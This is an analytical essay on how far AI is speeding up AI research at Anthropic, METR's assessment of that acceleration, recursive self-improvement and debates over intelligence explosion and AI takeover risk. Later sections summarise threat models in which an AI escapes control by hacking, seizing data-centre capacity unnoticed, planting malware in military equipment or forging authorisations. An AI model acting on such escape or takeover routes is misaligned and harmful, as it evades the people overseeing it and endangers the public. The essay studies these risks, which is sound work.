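According to figures Anthropic published in mid-2026, which The Decoder summarised, Claude's share of the company's code was over 80%, and engineers were shipping eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) reports a securities filing in which Anthropic put Claude's share of code contributions that month at over 90%. In the third quarter, each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day as in 2024.

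These figures measure the amount of code, so they don't show whether anyone needed it. They are also hard to reconcile. If Claude wrote exactly 90% of the code, the remaining 10% would be 4.5 times as much as an engineer contributed in 2024. Engineers are unlikely to be writing that much more by hand, so either Claude's share is well above 90% or the two figures are based on different ways of counting code.

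Another of Anthropic's measures covers research as well as code. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with under 1% in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so Claude was in effect judging its own contribution. A constant bias would distort the level more than the rise. If the raters credited Claude with twice its true share in both months, the real figures would be 13% and under 0.5%, which is still at least a 26-fold increase. But a bias that grew over the six months could exaggerate the rise. The share is also a poor guide to importance, because Claude might have led the least important quarter of the work.

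Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such forecasts depend heavily on the shape of the curve. If Claude's share rose from 1% to 26% in six months, a straight line through those two points would reach 51% in February 2027, while an S-shaped curve would reach about 92%.

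### From more code to more research

Eight times as much code does not mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to work out what the eightfold figure implied, using a simple model from economics:

U = M^β

- U is the researcher uplift, or how many times as much research each person gets done.
- M is how many times as much code each person produces.
- β is the share of working time that researchers spent on coding before AI helped them.

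With M = 8 and half of all time spent on coding, U is 2.83. The model assumes AI helps only with coding, so any help with reading, planning or writing would raise U.

It also assumes that coding and other research work can replace each other to a moderate degree. That may be wrong, but Kwa found that the uplift is nearly the same whether they replace each other easily or not. If they don't, researchers with fast coding tools will shift their time to whatever work is now the bottleneck, and they would produce eight times as much code only if AI had made each hour of coding about 23 times as productive. If they do, researchers will spend most of their time coding, and a roughly fivefold increase per hour is enough. The uplift is similar in both cases by mathematical coincidence, because 8 is close to e² (about 7.4).

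At 45 times as much code, the coincidence no longer helps. Putting 45 into Kwa's equations gives a much wider range, depending on the elasticity of substitution between coding and other research work:

| Elasticity | Uplift with 8 times the code | Uplift with 45 times the code |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.75 | 3.7 |
| 1 | 2.83 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 2.91 | 12.2 |

The lowest of the new values would require AI to make each hour of coding about 550 times as productive, with researchers spending only 4% of their time coding. That seems unlikely, so the higher values would be more likely if the code were as useful as before.

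The eightfold increase in code probably overstates how much AI speeds up research. AI may use more lines to do the same job. In a trial that METR ran in early 2025, developers wrote between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. With a middle value of 1.83, the eightfold increase shrinks to 4.4, and a version of Kwa's model that separates routine code from important code gives an uplift of about 2. Researchers also use AI to produce code they would never have bothered to write by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other and a second statistical method built for a single check. People may also enjoy programming this way. Developers in the 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

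Kwa's best guess for mid-2026 was an uplift of about 2.5 from coding agents alone, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. In Anthropic's March survey of its staff, the median respondent reported four times the usual output. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* called an uplift that large very unlikely and gave a low-confidence guess of about 1.55. No controlled trial has settled the question. METR wanted to run another, but couldn't because developers were too reluctant to work without AI.

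### Research tasks

The graded study that Salvaggio described found AI agents competent at engineering but poor at judging what evidence would answer a research question. Anthropic similarly writes in *When AI builds itself* that its own model, Claude, can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remain in its judgement when choosing goals. An engineer can give it a vague problem and let it find the method, as long as a person has decided that the problem is worth solving.

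The agreement is some evidence because the two sources have different interests. A company that sells Claude has no obvious reason to understate what it can do. Chen and colleagues describe a related problem in their survey of 139 papers on automated science. They report that automated researchers produce fluent papers whose claims are hard to audit.

It is harder to tell whether the newest models have closed the gap. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude from METR's tests of public models that the abilities relevant to AI research are rising fast and getting harder to measure. AISI had the same trouble with its hacking tests. Models also master computer-scored tasks first, so rising scores on those tasks are little evidence of how well models choose research questions.

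The best recent evidence on that point comes from interviews inside Anthropic in the autumn of 2026. Researchers told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help, but they described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Those interviews were part of a study of whether research at Anthropic is going faster. METR (2026) had earlier reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and did not think it adequately supported the claim that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed very little risk of catastrophe through automated research. Anthropic later gave METR much closer access, and METR published its findings on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

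Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the estimate at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) adds that the data covered unreleased models and included staff surveys, but that METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to the company's internal systems.

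The main published measurement uses AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's general capability index. METR found that the AECI scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only part of the uncertainty. When METR varied its method, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean hardly any acceleration, to 2.9. When it included models from all developers, the estimate was 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. From all the evidence it had seen, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were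 nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR also guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would then account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9. METR was confident that faster growth in the company's training compute had not caused the acceleration, but thought that other causes besides AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

The public can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR says Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic says it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. The removed material includes intermediate measurements, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR adds that much of this material had several plausible interpretations, so even a reader with the full version would have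 to use judgement.

Readers therefore depend on METR's competence and independence. METR took no payment, although Anthropic supplied free use of its models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations fund the group. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions. Partway through the work, before METR had reached any conclusion on the matter, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer.

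None of this suggests that METR inflated the result. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. METR's estimate deserves more weight than Anthropic's own counts of code because it measures the models the research produced. But it relies on benchmarks, and the best models already score close to the maximum on many of them. METR is also unsure how well the scores reflect ability in less clearly defined work.

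### Anthropic's threshold

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published commitments on dangerous capabilities, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause of the speedup.

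In April 2026, Anthropic described the acceleration of its research as "well short of" a sustained doubling due to AI. In August, it told the public that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this public statement with the private version of the August report, which gave a central estimate of just under 2. Anthropic considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, though it thought the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

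In a companion document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. By early November, Anthropic had stated in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the full version, thinks Anthropic has already met that threshold.

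The uncertainty range is 1.3 to 3, so nobody can say with confidence whether the company's figure is above or below 2, and a small difference in method can change the answer. For the argument about recursive self-improvement, the exact figure matters less than whether AI caused the increase and whether the increase is growing.

### What a doubled pace requires

Cotra argues that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Progress comes from both larger training runs and better algorithms, and AI researchers mainly improve the algorithms. Suppose each source used to contribute one unit of progress a year. If training compute keeps growing as before, doubling the total to four units requires three units from better algorithms, triple what they contributed before. Cotra estimates that algorithmic progress would have to be two to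 three times as fast.

Better algorithms depend on experiments as well as research labour. In a simple model where labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, the speed of algorithmic progress rises with the square root of the labour. Making progress two to three times as fast therefore takes four to nine times as much labour. Faster research also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra raises the estimate to account for the months that have already passed, reaching roughly ten times as much labour. Anthropic's staff have informally reported an uplift of about twelve times from internal models.

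Others put the required uplift lower. Kwa uses a formula from Greenblatt, without Cotra's allowance for ideas getting harder to find, in which doubling the pace of progress takes an uplift of about 3.5. Redwood Research calculated that an uplift of 4 would make progress only 1.75 times as fast. Depending on the model, then, a doubled pace could mean that researchers work 3.5 or ten times as fast.

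The higher figure is hard to reconcile with what AI still can't do. A researcher can work ten times as fast overall only if the tasks AI doesn't help with previously took up at most a tenth of their time. Choosing goals and judging results might fit within that tenth, or AI might be helping with them more than the interviews suggest. If neither is true, either the uplift is below ten or the pace has not doubled. The agreement between Cotra's estimate and the staff's reports is only weak support, because developers have badly misjudged their own speed in the past.

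### Whether the speed-up is growing

A doubled pace of AI progress counts as recursion only if better AI keeps raising the pace. If the pace stayed at twice the old rate, three years would bring six years' worth of progress. If it doubled again in each of the following two years, the same three years would bring fourteen years' worth. Measurements from the first year would look the same in both cases. Cotra writes that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. METR's headline figure can't show whether the acceleration compounds, because it is a single average for the period since October 2025.

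Several other figures rose during 2026. By Kwa's account, the amount of code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and eight times in the second. The uplift that staff reported for themselves rose from fourfold in March to about twelvefold in the autumn. The share of research that Claude led grew from almost nothing to a quarter. Figures like these could result from each model helping more than the last, but also from employees still learning to use the tools, or from the AI writing more and more code of little value.

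Cotra argues that even a steady doubled pace would involve recursion. If ideas get harder to find, Anthropic needs more research labour each year to keep up that pace, and it can't hire people fast enough. AI would have to provide the rest, so each model would have to help more than the one before. The argument is sound if returns to research have not improved. But if the extra help only makes up for harder ideas, the pace stays constant and there is no explosion.

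Kwa estimates that compute grows about threefold a year, enough to multiply the effective amount of research by about 1.6 each year even if AI contributed nothing new. Part of any future acceleration will therefore come from buying chips. To isolate the effect of AI, a company could give similar teams the same research problem and the same number of chips, with some teams using last year's model and others using this year's. If the teams with the newer model also produced a better successor, that would be direct evidence of recursion.

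Lorica reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic removed the analysis behind that finding. According to The Decoder, Anthropic said in mid-2026 that AI had not yet designed its own successor without people but might do so "sooner than most institutions are prepared for". The evidence so far makes some recursion at Anthropic likely, but whether it is strong enough to keep raising the pace of research is still unknown.

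### An agent that rewrites its own code

Recursion is easier to study in a small system that researchers can run repeatedly, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, the programming agent that rewrites its own harness. In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues began with one simple agent. In each round, the system picked an agent from its archive, had it propose a change to its own code, and tested the new version on programming problems. Versions that still worked went into the archive.

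The agent's score on SWE-bench, a collection of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Rewriting an agent is a programming task, so an agent that gets better at programming may also get better at rewriting itself. The researchers tested this by comparing the full system with a version that lacked self-improvement, which did significantly worse. A claim of recursive self-improvement needs this kind of comparison, because trying many changes could have raised the scores on its own.

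People still set most of the conditions, including the tests that defined improvement and the rules for selecting agents from the archive. The language model did not change, so even an agent that rewrote its harness perfectly could do no more than that model could with the best possible tools.

Most published work has similar limits. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers, and nearly all of them study systems that improve against a fixed outside standard, usually with automatic scoring and a person checking the outcome. Few systems validate and apply their own changes without human review, and even fewer also rewrite their own definition of "better". Chen and colleagues add that outsiders know only what AI companies choose to publish about their own practice, so the most advanced examples may be missing.

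### What AI researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had previously done so, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at non-profits. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and covered whether and how AI would automate AI research, what companies would do with such systems, and which risks and safeguards mattered most.

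Seventeen participants described much the same path, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of research while people set the direction, and finally runs complete research projects. One researcher at a leading company thought a model that is really good at coding is "almost already very good" at machine-learning research. The graded study of research agents is a reason to doubt that good engineering is enough for research.

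Almost all the interviewees were willing to discuss an intelligence explosion as a natural result of automating research, but they had very different views on when it would come and how fast it would be. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. The company researchers had seen unreleased models and knew how their colleagues used them. They also worked for firms whose value depends on rapid progress, and may have chosen to work there because they already expected it. The interviews can't show which of these explains the difference.

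Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. This is poor evidence of what AI researchers in general believe, because people who think the subject is important were much more likely to be in the sample. Field and colleagues recruited partly through published papers on recursive self-improvement and related workshops, and found ten of the participants through recommendations and professional contacts. Only about one in seven of the 182 people invited agreed to take part. For some of the results, the researchers used Claude to sort participants' positions into categories, though one researcher read the transcripts and developed the themes.

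Seventeen of the people interviewed expected companies to increasingly keep models with advanced programming or research skills for internal use. The reason they gave most often was that selling such a model would help rivals catch up. Ten mentioned limited computing power, which a company can use either to serve customers or to do its own research. Others thought companies would have to release their best models because they need revenue to satisfy investors. Participants disagreed about whether governments should set red lines, which are limits that would trigger a strong response if a developer crossed them. Nearly all supported measures to make companies more open about what they were doing.

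Adding Anthropic's latest internal models raised the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9. According to Mowshowitz, this made it much harder to argue that there was one jump with Claude Mythos Preview and no change in the underlying pace, as someone could from the public models alone.

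## Who has to prove what, and how much depends on the two claims

A claim can be very likely without a priori support, meaning reasons drawn from concepts, logic or mathematics. Critics are right that nothing in the concept of AGI guarantees skilled hacking or rapid self-improvement, since an emulated poet could be generally intelligent and capable of neither. Nothing in the concept of a bridge guarantees that it will carry a lorry either, but engineers are confident about most bridges because they have calculated the loads and seen similar bridges stand. Nearly all forecasts depend on reasons of this kind, including forecasts that AI will stay harmless.

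A long failure to find a proof is some evidence against a claim that logic could settle. But nobody should expect a proof about how well an unbuilt machine will perform, so the lack of one is almost no evidence either way.

The complaint succeeds against anyone who treats the claims as certain, as Good did when he wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Suppose the fair probabilities are 0.6 for one claim and 0.5 for the other, and the two are independent. A scenario that needs both then has at most a 30% chance, so someone who takes both for granted may make it look more than three times as likely as it is. The complaint also succeeds against anyone who makes hacking part of the meaning of "AGI" and then expects it of whatever system a company calls an AGI. If later tests support a claim that somebody made in 2011 without reasons, that person's confidence in it was still unjustified.

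### How extraordinary the claims are

Thorstad demands more of people who predict an intelligence explosion. He holds that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and defines an extraordinary claim as one with a low prior probability, which is the probability it deserves before we consider the evidence for it. It is not enough to show that very fast growth is physically possible, or that a few considerations point towards it. His demand follows from Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities:

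odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. A claim with a prior of 1% has odds of 1 to 99, so it needs a likelihood ratio of 99 to become as likely as not. With a prior of 20%, a ratio of 4 is enough.

The prior depends on the exact claim. Thorstad argues against the claim that intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until machines are as far beyond people as people are beyond mice. He points out that intelligence growing by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. In one of Bostrom's models, it doubles in 7.5 months, increases a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18. Hardly anything has ever grown like that, so a low prior is fair. But Thorstad distinguishes this hypothesis from weaker economic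 claims, which he considers contentious but worth serious attention. It would not be extraordinary for AI to speed up AI research for a few rounds, or for an AGI to hack well, since many people hack for a living.

People also choose different priors because they compare the future with different periods. In *The Basic Argument for AI Safety*, the philosopher Richard Chappell (2026) called for precautions against artificial superintelligence. A reader objected that any single decade has far less than a 1% chance of producing it. Chappell replied that a decade with surprising progress and worried experts is much likelier to produce it than an average one. The reader then cited Ada Lovelace, who in 1843 warned against exaggerated ideas of the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer. Computing seemed to be advancing quickly then, but the first general-purpose digital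 computer was a century away. Chappell answered that people in 1843 should have considered rapid progress likelier than in an arbitrary decade, but should still have been about 99% sure that they would soon hit an obstacle.

Another reader started with a 25% chance of AGI within a century, or an average of 2.5% per decade, and divided that by five for the next decade to get 0.5%. Waiting to see who is right would not help much. If one forecaster gives AGI a 2% chance in the next ten years, another gives it 0.002%, and it doesn't arrive, the result would barely favour the second forecaster, because the first had also given that outcome a 98% chance.

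### The opposite claims need reasons too

Someone who says that an AGI would hack badly is making a forecast and needs reasons for it, while someone who only doubts that it would hack well is not making a forecast. The claim that progress will stop near human level is also a forecast that needs reasons.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, use this point to put the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk. They ask how humanity is supposed to survive, and consider four answers:

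- Scientific barriers prevent extremely powerful AI.
- Humanity bans it.
- Its goals keep it from destroying us.
- People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems.

The first answer, which they call a technical plateau, needs as much support as the claim of an explosion does. They argue against it by citing the possibility of recursive self-improvement and the steady gains developers have made by using more computing power.

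Their question is fair to anyone who is confident that humanity will survive, but that person doesn't have to be confident in any single answer. If each of the four safeguards had a 50% chance of working after the earlier ones had failed, all four would fail only about 6% of the time. The question is less fair to someone who only doubts a step in the argument for danger, because that person hasn't claimed that humanity will survive.

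A halt near human level is also a narrow prediction, because it is only one of several possible outcomes. AI could stop well below people, stop near them, pass them slowly or pass them in an intelligence explosion. Thorstad rejects only the last. Anyone who predicts a halt near human level has to explain why progress would end there. Salib's suggestion that AIs would refuse to build more capable successors is one such explanation.

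A fair default is to start from the most similar known cases and ask for reasons from anyone who expects something different. Today's leading models became better at hacking as they became better at programming, so anyone who expects an AGI built like them to be a poor hacker has to explain why. If the AGI were instead an emulation of a poet's brain, the burden would fall on anyone who expected it to hack well. For self-improvement, the most similar cases are technologies that helped people make better technology. These have usually brought growth without an explosion, so predicting an explosion requires more evidence than predicting that AI will be useful in AI research.

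Who should do the work of persuading is a separate, practical question. In *Set Sail For Fail?*, José Luis Ricón compares the literature on AI risk with homeopathy, which most people dismiss without reading its journals. Checking the case for nanotechnology or recursive self-improvement takes so long that a sceptic may reasonably not bother, so he wants believers to offer arguments that don't need either. This is good advice about persuasion, but how long it takes to check a claim has no bearing on whether it is true. Ricón also warns against assuming that whatever physics doesn't obviously forbid is likely. The laws of physics may rule out more than anyone can prove from first principles, and physical systems are hard to build.

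### Acting on a small probability

Chappell argues that if there is even a 1% chance that people will develop a technology within a decade that humanity might not survive, the risk calls for urgent research and precautions. He leaves open what the precautions should be.

A less dramatic case shows why this can be reasonable. Suppose a group of hospitals can spend $1 million on security that would halve its chance of suffering a $1 billion attack by an AI. On average, the spending pays for itself if the chance of an attack is above 0.2%, so managers should buy the security even if they are 99% sure that no attack will come. Buying it gives them no reason to think an attack is more likely, though. Likewise, precaution lowers the probability needed to justify acting, but it is not evidence for either claim.

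People who propose a precaution still have to show that it would work. The reader who disputed Chappell's figures also argued that AI safety already gets plenty of attention, and that nobody can usefully study a technology that doesn't exist. The second objection has little force against preparing for AI hackers, because defenders can test existing models and repair the flaws they find, but it has more force against plans for controlling a superintelligence. Precautions can also do harm. A rule that kept capable models away from everyone would stop people from using them to repair software.

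### How the two claims combine

Suppose there is a 0.6 probability that the first AGI hacks well and a 0.5 probability that AI rapidly improves itself. These numbers are only for illustration. They don't determine how likely it is that both claims are true, because that depends on how the claims are linked. The rule is:

P(at least one) = 0.6 + 0.5 − P(both)

The probability that both claims are true is at most 0.5, the probability of the less likely claim. It is at least 0.1, because the two claims' probabilities add up to 1.1 and the probability that at least one is true can't exceed 1.

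| Link between the claims | Both true | At least one true |
|---|---|---|
| As opposed as possible | 0.1 | 1 |
| Independent | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Both depend on programming skill | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| As closely linked as possible | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The third row comes from a simple model. An AI needs programming skill to find flaws in software, write training code and run experiments. Say there is a 60% chance that the first AGI is an excellent programmer. If it is, it has a 90% chance of hacking well and AI has a 75% chance of rapidly improving itself. If it isn't, the chances are 15% and 12.5%. The overall probabilities are still 60% and 50%, but the chance that both claims are true is 41%, compared with 30% if they were independent. The chance that neither is true also rises, from 20% to 31%.

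Because of this link, evidence for one claim is evidence for the other. In the model, learning that the AGI hacks well raises the probability of rapid self-improvement from 0.5 to about 0.69. The real link may be weaker, because AI research also needs large experiments and good judgement about which questions to ask. Fodor's criticism of Bostrom even suggests a negative link, because Fodor thinks a rapid rise is highly unlikely under the conception of intelligence that best supports the hacking claim.

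A close link between the two claims makes a takeover scenario that needs both more likely, but it makes an argument that needs only one of them less likely to succeed. The Singularity Institute's case that many separate paths lead to danger is therefore weaker if every path starts with an AI that programs well.

### Danger without self-improvement

In *Set Sail For Fail?* (2022), Ricón asked how dangerous an AI would be without what he called the "sci-fi" elements. He assumed that advanced nanotechnology was impossible, and that the AI could improve itself only slightly and could not manipulate people better than the best human con artist. The AI still had speed, a memory of all public data and superior planning. He compared it to a company the size of Google whose employees share thoughts, remember whatever they like and think a hundred times faster than other people. He also gave it a harmful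 goal and assumed that all safety measures had failed, so his essay is about what such a system could do, not how likely anyone is to build one.

Ricón still found plenty of risk, but many of his scenarios depend on hacking. In one, the AI breaks into a department store's records, recognises the name of someone in the US nuclear chain of command, and has that person's phone stolen. In another, it inserts malicious software into military equipment during manufacture. In a third, which depends more on fraud, the AI uses a stolen identity to open a company, hires an assistant who never meets the "founder", and gradually builds a factory run by robots.

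He also noted that GPT-3 needed about 350 gigabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has, and he expected an AGI to need more. He thought it could therefore copy itself usefully only to large data centres, and that a few well-defended cloud companies might be able to stop it. A reviewer, Carl Shulman, replied that an AI could seize part of a data centre without the owners noticing. Without self-improvement, the argument depends more on the hacking claim, because the AI might not become intelligent enough to find another way out.

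Nate Soares of MIRI and his co-author Bensinger argue in *Why all the fuss about recursive self-improvement?* that the first AGI's mind might be so complicated that it could work out how to kill everyone before it could work out how to improve itself. They still consider the argument from self-improvement sound. They say its purpose around 2008 was to answer people who thought AI could never far exceed humans, and that it didn't depend on the first AGI rewriting its own code. A commenter disputes this history because the Singularity Institute had planned to build an AI that would rewrite its own code.

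Soares and Bensinger also say that DeepMind's AlphaZero vindicated the argument by surpassing human players. But AlphaZero used the same learning method throughout, so it is not an example of recursive self-improvement.

*How Deadly Will Roughly-Human-Level AGI Be?*, an August 2022 post, takes up Soares's suggestion and argues that many fast copies of a human-level AI, all with the same values, could develop world-ending technology if they could "take over their servers". The argument needs no self-improvement, but it depends on hacking or some other way of escaping control. One commenter objected that so many fast, perfectly coordinated copies already amount to a superintelligence. A human-level AI might instead run fifty times slower than a person for its first few decades.

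Thorstad welcomes arguments that don't need an intelligence explosion, but thinks their proponents have more to prove. If AI becomes powerful slowly, people and rival projects have time to react, so it is harder to show that AI would come to dominate the world. The AI would also have more ordinary powers. One such argument, by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, relies on hacking, money, coordination, social influence and access to weapons. Thorstad asks how these would lead to an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He cites growing agreement that even using every existing nuclear weapon to kill as many people as possible would probably fall far short of that. So a skilled AI hacker could do enormous damage without coming close to causing such a catastrophe. How much an argument relies on the two claims depends partly on how bad an outcome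 it predicts.

### Danger without either claim

An AI doesn't need to seize power that people have already given it. Cappelen and colleagues imagine millions of human-level AIs that are put in charge of weapons systems and large parts of the economy, and then come into conflict with people. Salib writes that people could use an AI that had never improved itself for bioterrorism or chemical warfare.

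Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, proposes a formula for an AI's power to affect the world:

competence = I × K × C + K × C + C

I is intelligence, K is relevant knowledge and C is control, meaning the actions the AI is able and permitted to take. Each ranges from 0 to 1. A system with perfect intelligence and knowledge but a C of 0.1 scores 0.3, while one with no intelligence or knowledge but a C of 0.9 scores 0.9. Luuk counts hacking as a way to increase C, but an owner can also increase it by handing over passwords. The formula is a rough hypothesis.

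Luuk also simulated agents searching for useful discoveries. In a digital setting, a superintelligent agent finished 8.6 times as fast as an ordinary one. When ten of the hundred steps required authorisation, it finished only 2.8 times as fast. The simulated agents could not avoid the authorisations, but a skilled hacker might be able to forge them, so this protection would be weakest if the hacking claim were true.

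Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, examines a broader argument for existential risk. The argument is that advanced AI will probably pursue goals, those goals will probably be bad for people, and AI will be able to take control of the future. An intelligence explosion is only one way AI could gain that ability. AI could also gain power gradually or be dangerous as soon as it was built.

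Several of the gaps Grace finds still affect the two claims. A feedback loop can be slow, so finding one doesn't show that an explosion will follow. Nobody knows how far performance at important tasks could rise above the human level, though Grace guesses that it could rise a lot. Intelligence may also bring less power than people expect. Grace cites a rough estimate that people with an IQ of 130 earn $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than people of average IQ. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

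One reply is that people are too alike for us to learn much about machines from such comparisons. Grace counters that chess programs reached amateur level in the 1950s but world-champion level only in 1997. AI has improved much faster at hacking. Models went from failing all of AISI's expert tasks to completing most of them in about a year. This shows that AI can cross the human range quickly at some tasks, but not that it gains power by doing so.

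Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, reply that most of the gaps disappear in a slightly different version of the argument. In this version, it doesn't matter much whether the first superhuman AI could overpower humanity, because developers will keep building more capable systems and a later one could. The argument then doesn't require an intelligence explosion, but it also doesn't establish when the danger would arrive. Thorstad points out that a distant danger is a weaker reason to act now, since later generations will know more about the technology and have more money to spend on safety.

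Grace's last objection is that much the same argument seems to apply to corporations. They pursue goals that differ from ours and can do far more than any individual, yet few people expect them to destroy humanity. *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* lists this as an objection to an argument whose premises include neither hacking nor self-improvement. Defenders of that argument must explain how AI differs from a corporation. Rapid self-improvement would be one clear difference, because a corporation can't double its employees' intelligence every few months. Hacking would be a smaller one, since a corporation can hire hackers. Without the two claims, defenders need another difference, such as that corporations are made up of people, who can refuse to take part. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could think it overwhelmingly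 likely.
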